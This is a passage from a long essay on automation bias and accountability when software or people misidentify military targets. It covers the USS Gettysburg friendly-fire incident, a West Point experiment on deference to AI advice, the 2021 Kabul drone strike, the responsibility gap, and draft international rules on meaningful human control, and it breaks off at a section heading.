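The Vincennes is only partly a case of algorithm aversion. The crew disregarded accurate data, but their mistaken belief also began with a machine reading, and they never had a correct classification to reject. Both the Vincennes and Patriot crews accepted a wrong identification without checking it against independent evidence. The Vincennes crew had such evidence on their consoles, but the Patriot crew had almost none.

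An accident in which nobody died shows how dangerous an error of omission can be. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American Super Hornet jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first crew ejected just before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, those aboard the cruiser mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile like those the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired at the ships that night.

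Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that both jets were tagged "unknown" rather than "friendly". Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the cruiser's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. The people on watch did not know about the IFF fault. Navy investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. An operator who believes this has reason to treat a missing "friendly" tag as evidence that an aircraft is hostile, even though the missing tag is uninformative when the IFF is broken. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale records made a similar mistake.

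Despite the faults, the investigators held that the captain's decision was wrong on the total information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error partly to a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge a mistake strongly enough. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. After a pilot radioed, "Stop shooting at us," almost five minutes passed before the officer in charge of the watch gave any order to stop.

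### Testing cadets and the public

Accident records overstate how often people miss a machine's wrong identification, because nobody investigates when an operator doubts the identification and holds fire. Experiments can count both the errors people catch and the ones they miss.

In the largest study of this question, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. People were more likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Automation bias also varied with knowledge of AI, in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

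Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin then gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or enemy from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Five were easy, with enough visible to be certain, and five were hard, where something could completely hide one of the features. For each picture, participants gave an answer, then usually received advice and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in training, and whether it was right. This made eight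 conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the scored trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Cadets changed their answer more often after advice from a tested adviser (8.5 per cent of cases) than from one still in training (4.6 per cent), while the public did so about equally often (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of scored trials.

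Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. Cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time when the AI advised them and 6.1 per cent when the analyst did. The public did so 12.1 per cent of the time for the AI and 11.1 per cent for the analyst. Much of what the experiment measured may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which would also affect an officer whose information came from a colleague, as on the Vincennes.

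### What the percentages measure

The paper gives a second pair of rates for following wrong advice, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These are about twice the first pair because they exclude trials where the advice was right.

Each of the 236 cadets saw five easy pictures, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI. That makes about 524 easy trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), close to the 516 that the researchers scored. The 3.9 per cent therefore seems to cover every easy trial with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct and cadets had no wrong advice to follow.

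| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Scored trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which people switched to wrong AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all scored trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted rate from the statistical model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates come from a model of 870 trials with wrong advice. The model allows for differences in age, sex, practice scores and experience of AI. Plausible values for the true rate range from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. The adjusted rates are better for judging a human safeguard because they give the chance that a reviewer adopts the machine's mistake when it makes one.

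Even so, these figures overstate how often reviewers caught the AI's mistakes. Someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to change their answer, and would count as having rejected the bad advice. The cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in the practice trials. If they did equally well on the easy pictures, they began with the right answer in about 199 of the 258 trials with wrong advice, and switched to the wrong one in 20 of those. That leaves 179 right answers, a detection rate of about 69 per cent rather than 92. The same calculation for the public, who were right 52 per cent of the time in practice trials, gives about 34 per cent. These are rough estimates, since the practice trials had no time limit.

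The 45 per cent figure for rejecting good advice has the opposite problem. It appears to include everyone who began with the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it. On the same assumptions, the cadets began with a wrong answer in about 59 of the trials with correct advice and corrected about 29, so they would have rejected good advice in around 6 per cent of scored trials. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. Cadets who needed the help still seem to have refused it about half the time, which may reflect algorithm aversion, but the published figure does not measure that. Small differences in how the advice was divided would change these estimates a good deal.

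### From aircraft pictures to target lists

The cadets had less time per decision than the Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, but they did far better than his check could have done because the easy pictures showed enough to check the AI's advice. A cadet who doubted the AI could look at the wing tips again, but an officer who sees only a name and a score has nothing to compare the score with. More time would not help him unless he could also open the file behind the score. The researchers left the hard pictures out of their measure of bias because participants could not verify the advice, and those trials most resemble a list of suspects.

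The order of events also made it easier for the participants to catch errors. They committed to an answer before they received any advice, which gave them a reason to notice when the advice disagreed. A targeting officer usually starts with the machine's proposal, such as "militant, 87 out of 100", and so has no earlier judgement to compare it with.

The experiment also lacked the pressure of a command centre, since no one died from a wrong answer, no superior wanted more targets, and no gunboats were approaching. Nor could the test detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The staff at Minab and the crew of the Gettysburg could not have made an equivalent mistake in this test.

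The comparison between the two groups is also weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the cadets' advantage to military education and training in AI, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely used, and the cadets took it in 2025. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but how people treat an AI's advice may depend on it. Only 236 of the 529 cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so.

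A more basic difficulty is that the public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance. People who are guessing can reasonably follow an adviser that has supposedly been extensively tested, and it would be odd to call that bias. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and the gap remains, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. The cadets may have resisted the AI mainly because they could do the job without it.

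Whatever its cause, this finding suggests that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes when they have the skill and information to reach the answer themselves. It is less informative about targeting software that is attractive because it handles more data than people can examine.

### Better machines and better checks

People may check a machine's identifications less well when the machine is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The aids differed in consistency as well as accuracy, so the comparison does not show that every improvement makes reviewers worse. The likely explanation is that someone who has seen a machine be right a hundred times in a row has little reason to look hard at the next case.

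If a machine gets a share *e* of its identifications wrong and reviewers catch a share *d* of those mistakes, uncaught mistakes make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all identifications. Suppose, with invented figures, that a poor system makes 20 mistakes in 100 identifications and reviewers catch 60 per cent of them, so eight get through. A better system makes five mistakes in 100, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20 per cent, so four get through. The better system still does less harm, although its reviewers catch only one mistake, compared with twelve for the poor system.

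If officers lower the threshold, or the enemy changes its habits, and the better system also starts to make 20 errors in 100, its relaxed reviewers will let 16 through, twice as many as before. An army that points to its human reviewers as a safeguard therefore needs to know their current detection rate, not the rate from when they distrusted the machine. It could measure that rate much as the experimenters did, by putting deliberate mistakes among the proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

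There is less evidence about what raises the detection rate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations are less reliable. Those that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. For example, a reviewer who reads that a man scored highly because he often changed phones may feel that they have checked the identification, when they have only learned what raised the score.

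Telling people how well a system has performed in tests may also help, at least if they have some training. The cadets were more willing to follow an adviser described as well tested, which is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment, though, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. Test results would also be a poor guide for reviewers in a war if the system had passed under conditions that no longer applied.

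The accident inquiries recommended more specific remedies. After the Tornado was shot down, the head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and to have a cockpit warning for every way its IFF could fail. Either measure would have alerted the crew to the IFF failure. After the Vincennes incident, Crowe wanted altitude shown on the large screen and a rule that a senior air-defence officer confirm important reports, especially when the captain was about to fire. All these measures give independent information to someone who can stop the shot, without relying on that person to be more sceptical.

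Fixing the Gettysburg's procedures doesn't necessarily fix the system, because its IFF problem also affected other ships with Aegis. Navy officials told The War Zone that the service had spent more than $55 million since the accident on correcting Aegis faults. It has also begun 15 training initiatives. Neither figure measures how many wrong identifications its crews now catch.

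## Who answers for a wrong identification: the Kabul strike of 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a family's courtyard in Kabul, killing three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an electrical engineer who worked for an American charity, Nutrition & Education International. The people directing the drone had watched him for eight hours and believed he was about to attack the city's airport. Nobody has reported that software picked him out, so the strike shows how hard it can be to hold anyone to account for a wrong identification even when people made it.

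### Eight hours of errands

Three days earlier a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside the airport, where the United States was evacuating people before its last troops left. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie, then its head, said his forces had received more than 60 reports of threats in the 36 hours before the strike, some of them conflicting. He said intelligence suggested that ISIS-K planners were using a particular compound, and that a white Toyota Corolla kept coming up in reports about the next attack. The strike team, which Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* places in Qatar, put as many as six drones over the compound.

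At 8.52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived at the compound. McKenzie said his forces chose the car because of this visit and followed it for the rest of the day. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* and later press reports explain what Ahmadi was doing.

| What the drones filmed | What the strike team made of it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Men collect a bag at the compound | It fitted intelligence about how ISIS-K had carried out the airport bombing | The bag held a laptop belonging to Ahmadi's boss |
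| Men unload bags and jugs at a second compound | A report had just arrived that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | They were at the charity's office |
| Men load containers into the boot | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home, where the supply was unreliable |
| The car makes many stops across the city | An "erratic route" | Ahmadi was driving colleagues to and from work |
| A man walks up to the parked car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, who had once worked for the American military as a contractor |

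McKenzie maintained that the first compound belonged to ISIS-K, citing rockets launched from it less than a day later. Just Security cites *New York Times* reporting that the military still did not know where the ISIS-K building was. Even if McKenzie was right, the case against Ahmadi began with one short visit in the most common car in Afghanistan.

The rest came from interpretation, and many small misreadings can add up to near certainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a white Corolla leaving the compound had a 2 per cent chance of carrying a bomb. Analysts then see five things and judge each to be five times as likely if the driver is a bomber as if he is not. They end up more than 98 per cent sure. But drivers all over Kabul carry bags and water. If each observation was really only 1.2 times as likely with a bomber, the chance should have risen only to about 5 per cent. McKenzie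 stressed that the strike was not rushed, but eight hours of watching may have made the error worse, since each misread errand would have made the team more certain.

At 4.51 p.m. Ahmadi backed his car into his courtyard, about three kilometres from the airport, and children from the family ran out to meet him. The missile hit two minutes later. The strike team had reported only two adults at the scene. The military's video shows children in the courtyard two minutes before launch, and two children and four adults nine seconds before it. CIA analysts reportedly had indications that children were there, but they worked elsewhere and their information did not arrive in time. According to the ACLU, which represented the family, the dead included three of Ahmadi's sons, aged 20, 16 and 10, and a two-year-old niece.

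The explosion was larger than a Hellfire missile should cause, which seemed to prove the team right. U.S. Central Command announced the same day that "significant secondary explosions" pointed to a large amount of explosives in the car. McKenzie later said the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* show that some staff learned about 20 minutes after the strike that civilians might have died, and that within three hours analysts believed three children had been killed. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, still called it "righteous".

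The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after a *New York Times* investigation identified Ahmadi. Reporters in Kabul had reconstructed his day almost minute by minute, partly from security camera footage. Outside investigators could not reconstruct events in this detail after the strike near Radda, in rural Yemen.

### An inquiry that punished no one

The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, to investigate. According to the Department of Defense fact sheet *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who were directly involved in the strike. It concluded that those involved had sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat but were wrong about the car, its contents and the people nearby. The causes were mistakes in carrying out the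 strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs.

Said found no breach of the law of war and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people. He recommended measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation and a review of how teams look for civilians before a strike. In the Just Security essay, a former official who had defended the professionalism of drone crews called these proposals too modest, since the military had had two decades to develop safeguards against such a well-known bias.

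The full report is classified. Said left any discipline to the chain of command, which meant McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command. Neither recommended any. *No punishments for deadly US drone strike in Kabul* (Martinez, 2021) reports that in December the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, attributed the deaths to a breakdown in process, not to negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

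In September McKenzie had said, "I am fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome." He was later one of the two people who decided whether to discipline anyone for it. That left him badly placed to judge his own conduct, even if he judged his subordinates fairly.

An accountability gap is a wrongful death for which no person can fairly or legally be held to answer. The Kabul strike partly fits that definition. If Said's findings are right, nobody committed a crime, and it would have been unfair to make a single analyst answer for a mistake that 22 people helped to make. But the military can discipline people who have committed no crime. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, also in Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the building for one under Taliban control. More than 40 people died. Central Command disciplined 16 service members, some with reprimands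 and one with removal from command, and prosecuted none of them. Commanders could have done something similar after Kabul, so the lack of accountability was not inevitable. They decided against it, and one argument for their decision is that crews who fear for their careers may hesitate when a real bomber is driving towards the gate.

### If a program had picked the car

Suppose a program had tracked every car in Kabul and given Ahmadi's the highest score for resembling a car bomb, and an officer had then approved the strike.

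That officer would be the obvious person to charge, but would have a defence. War crimes require intent or something close to it. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, even a careless mistake of fact excuses people if it means they lacked the required intent. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The UN mission that investigated the Minab school strike also relied on recklessness.

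Software could affect the officer's case in either direction. If tests had shown that the program was right nine times out of ten, the officer could argue that it was reasonable to believe it. If the officer knew that the score was the only evidence and that nobody had checked it, prosecutors could argue that the officer had knowingly taken a serious risk. The more officers know about a system's errors, the harder it becomes for them to plead an honest mistake. This gives an army a bad reason to keep its officers ignorant. (American military law also has lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty, for which negligence can be enough.)

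The commander who set the program's threshold would have decided roughly how many innocent drivers it flagged, but not which ones. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I require commanders to prevent and punish breaches by their subordinates, and a commander can be liable for ignoring information that a subordinate was about to commit one. This doctrine of command responsibility works badly here because it depends on a subordinate's wrongdoing. If every officer who approved a strike made an honest mistake, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for.

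Prosecutors would then have to charge the commander directly, perhaps with launching attacks while knowing that they would strike civilians and fighters without distinction. The charge would be easier to prove if staff had shown the commander a sample in which three in ten of the people flagged were civilians, and the commander had lowered the threshold anyway. If nobody took a sample, proving what the commander knew would be much harder. Failing to take one might breach the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets, but that breach is not by itself a war crime.

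The analyst or data owner is usually further from the killing. The Kabul analysts who mistook water for explosives were making a judgement about that car on that day, but a developer who puts the wrong people in the training data makes a mistake about a whole category, perhaps months before the war. Someone who recorded a building correctly may have made no mistake if it later became a school. Sometimes nobody owns the data, as when American auditors could find no office responsible for biometric records being moved from Afghanistan to West Virginia.

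Manufacturers are also hard to hold liable. The International Criminal Court cannot try companies. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of the passengers sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed both sets of claims, holding that federal law protects the government from suits over combat and that this protection extends to its contractors. A manufacturer can also blame the data or the user, as Palantir did after Minab. This will sometimes be fair, because a program that accurately reports an outdated entry has not malfunctioned.

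### The responsibility gap

Each of these people has a partial excuse, and together the excuses may leave no one responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn make this unavoidable. Sparrow used the problem to argue against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their combined argument has five steps, and the first three come from Matthias.

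1. People are justly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted.
3. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be justly responsible for them.
4. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially the deaths of civilians.
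5. It is therefore wrong to use weapons that typically make this impossible.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. Its developers make sure it almost never misses a cancer, so it wrongly diagnoses more healthy people. A human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias rejects that solution because the program exists for places with no expert. The same problem affects any army that buys software because it has too few analysts and then relies on analysts to catch the software's mistakes.

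Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers three candidates for blame in a passage quoted by Danaher (2017) in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*. The more autonomous the machine, the less its designers can answer for what it does. Holding the officer who sent it responsible would mean blaming the officer for actions that the officer could not control. The machine cannot be punished, so in Sparrow's view it cannot be responsible either.

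His reason for the fourth step is respect for the dead. Killing people when no one is answerable for their deaths treats them like vermin, he writes, and their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A practical reason is that war crimes go unpunished if courts cannot find anyone to try.

Sparrow accepts that his problem does not arise while a person approves each use of force. His argument therefore does not directly apply to decision-support systems, unless approval has become such a formality that the approving officer has no more control than the officer who sent the aircraft. Sparrow doubts that human approval will last, because the speed of battle will make waiting for it a disadvantage.

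The second step is weakest when the software identifies targets by scoring them. Simple arithmetic would have shown that SKYNET would flag many people who were not couriers, although nobody could have predicted that it would rank a journalist so highly. A commander who knows a system's error rate can foresee that it will mark innocent people, though not which ones. Gunners who fire shells that are known to scatter are in a similar position, and they are still considered responsible for where the shells land. That a program's individual mistakes are unpredictable is a weak excuse if its rate of mistakes is known. It is a better excuse if the enemy or the population changes its habits, because the old rate may then be wrong without anybody knowing.

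Johannes Himmelreich makes a related reply in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that the gap depends on the false assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm. People can be responsible for what happens under their command without carrying out each act themselves, and the commander in Sparrow's example could have kept the aircraft on the ground. He seems right about control, but responsibility also requires knowledge. A commander who had good reason to trust a system, and no warning that it would fail, could have prevented the deaths but does not deserve much blame for them.

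Others would divide the responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military hierarchy already does this, so that people at each level can answer for their part in what an autonomous weapon does. For example, the approving officer might answer for a careless check, and the commander for setting the threshold recklessly. But each person's share can become very small. Said's "aggregate process breakdown" was a finding of shared responsibility, and nobody was disciplined as a result.

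*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that a person could accept responsibility in advance as a condition of holding a prestigious post. An officer who had agreed to this would not be unfairly surprised by blame for a machine's actions. McKenzie similarly accepted full responsibility, but he did so after the strike and received no penalty. The proposal would need to specify what the office-holder will lose when the machine kills the wrong person.

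Kabul also raises a doubt about the fourth step. AFP's *Afghanistan war victims left 'without justice', UN says* (2026) reports a UN finding that most civilian victims of the 2001–2021 war have received no justice, reparation or even acknowledgement. If a war is just only when somebody answers for the deaths, that war did not meet the condition for most of its civilian victims, with or without learning machines. Sparrow could reply that he requires only that someone *can* be held responsible, and that failing to pursue a guilty person is a different wrong from having nobody to pursue. The distinction is sound, but it probably means little to a bereaved family.

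An army under pressure to name someone may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in a complicated automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. Public discussion focused much more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

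In a targeting cell, the person closest to a wrong identification would be the junior officer who clicked "approve". Blaming that officer would be fair if they had the time and information for a real check and did not bother. It would be much less fair if superiors had set a pace of hundreds of names a day and removed access to the underlying intelligence. The officer's signature would look the same in both cases. After the Kabul strike, the military avoided scapegoating anyone by holding nobody responsible.

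### The state and compensation

A state cannot escape responsibility by showing that none of its soldiers is to blame. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, has nearly the same rule. Both apply whether an analyst or a program made the wrong identification, because the state's forces carried out the attack.

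There must still be a breach of the law, and a state that did everything feasible to verify a target may say there was none. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is a breach by the state. The United States held that nobody had violated the law in the Kabul strike, so it offered "condolence payments", which, according to Drop Site News' *Kabul Drone Strike Survivors Give First Interview in the U.S*, are explicitly not compensation or an admission of fault.

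In October 2021 the Pentagon said it was working on payments and on relocating relatives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. pledges to pay relatives of Afghan civilians killed in drone strike* (2021), but Ahmadi's brother Emal said he had still not heard from anyone. The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023) found that the family had received nothing 20 months after the strike. Emal and another brother, Romal, were by then living in California, where volunteers were raising money for their expenses. The announcement of payments had put the family in danger, because people in Afghanistan's collapsing economy believed the family was about to become rich.

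Earlier payments to Afghan families had ranged from $131 to $35,000. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, more than $200,000 for each person aboard, also without admitting liability. Iran had taken that case to the International Court of Justice. The Taliban had just overthrown the Afghan government, so Ahmadi's relatives had no government to bring a case for them. Individuals who sue the United States over combat abroad generally lose, as did the two journalists who tried to challenge the kill lists.

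In a 2016 article, *War Torts*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable when autonomous weapons cause serious violations of the law of war, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a wrong that someone must pay for whether or not they committed a crime. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks. Under her proposal, families would not have to prove what an officer was thinking, and a court could award money during a criminal inquiry or after it had cleared everyone.

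Such a rule would also give armies and finance ministries a reason to find out how often targeting software is wrong. In the invented example, Israeli officers lowered Lavender's threshold and added 17,000 names, of which 5,100 were wrong. If the army attacked everyone added and had to pay $200,000 for each person wrongly identified, lowering the threshold would cost it about $1 billion, not counting payments for relatives killed with them.

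A rich state might treat payment as a licence to kill, though this seems less serious when the alternative is killing without paying. A more serious problem is that states would have to agree to the scheme, and those that carry out the most air strikes have the least reason to. A claimant would also have to show that the dead person was a civilian. If the state still insists that its identification was correct, as the Pentagon did when it rejected Barakat's claim, the family must again argue about secret evidence.

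### What an investigator would need

Said's team could work out what had gone wrong because it had the video, the intelligence reports and the strike team's communications, and it could ask the analysts why they thought the jugs held explosives. If a program had scored the car, the team would still have the video, but the video would not show what had raised the score, and the analysts might know only that the score was high.

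| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The score, the threshold that day and any earlier changes to it | Whether the person would have been a target a week before, and who changed that |
| The version of the program, its training data and its test results | What error rate the commander knew about or could have known about |
| The source and date of each item behind the score | Whether the file was out of date, or counted one suspicion several times |
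| What the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether anyone checked the identification |
| Proposals that reviewers rejected, with their reasons | Whether reviewers could and did disagree |
| What staff later learned about the dead | Whether the identification was right |

Good records can show who was not at fault as well as who was. The data tapes from the Vincennes cleared the ship's tracking system. Similarly, a log showing that reviewers had 20 seconds and no access to the intelligence would help an approving officer who risked being blamed for a failure they had little control over.

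No treaty on the law of war requires states to keep such logs. States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, which is hard without evidence, but each state decides what to record. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk civilian systems to log events automatically, but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. An employer in the EU may therefore have to keep better records of how software ranked job applicants than an army keeps of how it ranked targets. Armies may have secret internal rules on record-keeping. However, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2021) found in a partly redacted report on Central Command's targeting that the command had followed procedures before strikes, but that its documentation and assessment of civilian casualties "could be improved".

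A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for commanders who approve AI-recommended targets. It proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and any concern about its data, and that the commander acknowledge each before approving the strike. A record kept afterwards would list the model, the score, the checks and the concerns about the data. This is one contributor's suggestion to individual units, but it is more specific than most government policy.

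The article opens with an imagined commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a target with a confidence score of 0.94. Under the proposed procedure, an investigator would later find the 0.94 on file, but not the threshold, the time the commander spent on the decision, or the share of earlier targets with similar scores who turned out to be civilians. The investigator therefore could not tell whether 0.94 had been a good reason to fire.

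## Rules for human control over identification

Campaigners and many governments want common rules on how much people must do before a machine's identification leads to an attack. Most of them call for "meaningful human control", meaning that people must have real, informed power over decisions to use force. Diplomats have argued about the phrase for more than a decade, almost entirely in talks about autonomous weapons. Lavender and Maven only proposed or displayed targets, and people approved the strikes, so the rules under discussion would hardly affect them.

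### From a slogan to a test

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review new weapons. In April 2013 it published a paper on British policy. The government had promised that people would always control weapons, without explaining what control meant. The group asked for meaningful human control over every individual attack, and in a note for diplomats that November it listed what this involved. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the area, the weapon's effects and why anything has been suggested as a target. Someone must take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible must answer for the result.

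B., the Israeli officer who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, took a positive action every time. But he did not have to find out why the program had marked the man, so his check would not have met the group's demand for information.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact test in their 2018 article *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions when they respond to reasons. Their "tracking" condition requires the whole system, including the people who work with the machine, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Their "tracing" condition requires that the system's actions trace back to at least one person who understands what the machine can do and recognises their moral responsibility for its effects.

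The most important reason for or against striking a suspected militant is whether he is a fighter. If Lavender gave people higher scores for moving house after the evacuation order in Gaza, it was responding to the order and not to whether they were fighters, so tracking had failed. Tracing seems to have failed at Minab, where some staff reportedly misunderstood what Maven did and expected it to flag outdated records.

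This test does not require a person to approve each shot. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, with a trained crew in charge, could pass, while a system that needs human approval for every strike could fail. The test suits machine identification because it concerns what the identification responds to. But it is hard to apply, because any useful proxy responds to the right reason some of the time, and the two conditions do not specify how often is enough.

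### What the official texts require

The American rules refer to human "judgment" rather than "control". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. That flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers many kinds of weapon, but without a minimum it is hard to know what would break the rule.

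The directive defines an autonomous weapon system in the usual way, as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. Senior officials must approve most new weapons of this type before development and again before forces use them. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets an operator has selected, does not need this approval.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is stricter. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains the position the ICRC took in a paper that year. The ICRC accepts that machines can do technical work but holds that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon acts alone once activated, so the user must make that decision beforehand for every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. The user can realistically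 do this only by limiting the targets, the area and the time, so the ICRC wants rules that require such limits. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that attack people directly.

The UN text comes from a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The chair's draft of 5 June 2026 covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. It calls for an appropriate level of human judgement and control, which depends on the context and need not be constant or direct. Several delegations complained that this was too vague. Before the year's first formal session, one delegation wanted to ban systems that did not allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's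 *CCW Report*.

The chair removed the word "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it, and restored it in December because some delegations saw selection and identification as separate steps. A definition proposed between those dates described identification as scanning the surroundings and comparing a person or object with a stored target profile. This process is classification, since a profile describes a kind of target. Later drafts omit the definition.

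### How an approval changes the category

All three texts define an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without human intervention after it is activated. A system falls outside the definition if a person approves each target, however brief the approval.

Suppose a manufacturer connects a program like Lavender to armed drones. The program picks a man, a drone finds him, and an officer has two seconds to tap "approve". Under the American directive and the UN draft, this would be an autonomous weapon if it attacked without the tap. The tap counts as an operator selecting the target, although it adds no evidence against the man.

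Some delegations wanted the UN definition to cover systems that identify "and/or" select targets, because otherwise a system would be exempt if a person simply rubber-stamped its choices. Sari calls the concern valid but thinks the wording would not solve it. He would define autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets, with "select" covering everything from identification to final approval. Negotiators would then have to discuss which of those tasks people do and which the machine does.

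That could cover the armed drone, if negotiators agreed that a two-second tap contributes nothing to the selection. It would not cover Lavender. By Sari's own account, a program that only informs a decision is not a weapon, because at least one human decision separates its output from any use of force.

Programs that list targets are still subject to the law of war, because the duty to verify targets applies to every attack. They would be exempt only from what the new rules added, such as limits on area and time. The American requirement of appropriate judgement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it would apply to a guided bomb that hits a house, but not to the software that put the house on a list.

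### The November 2026 conference

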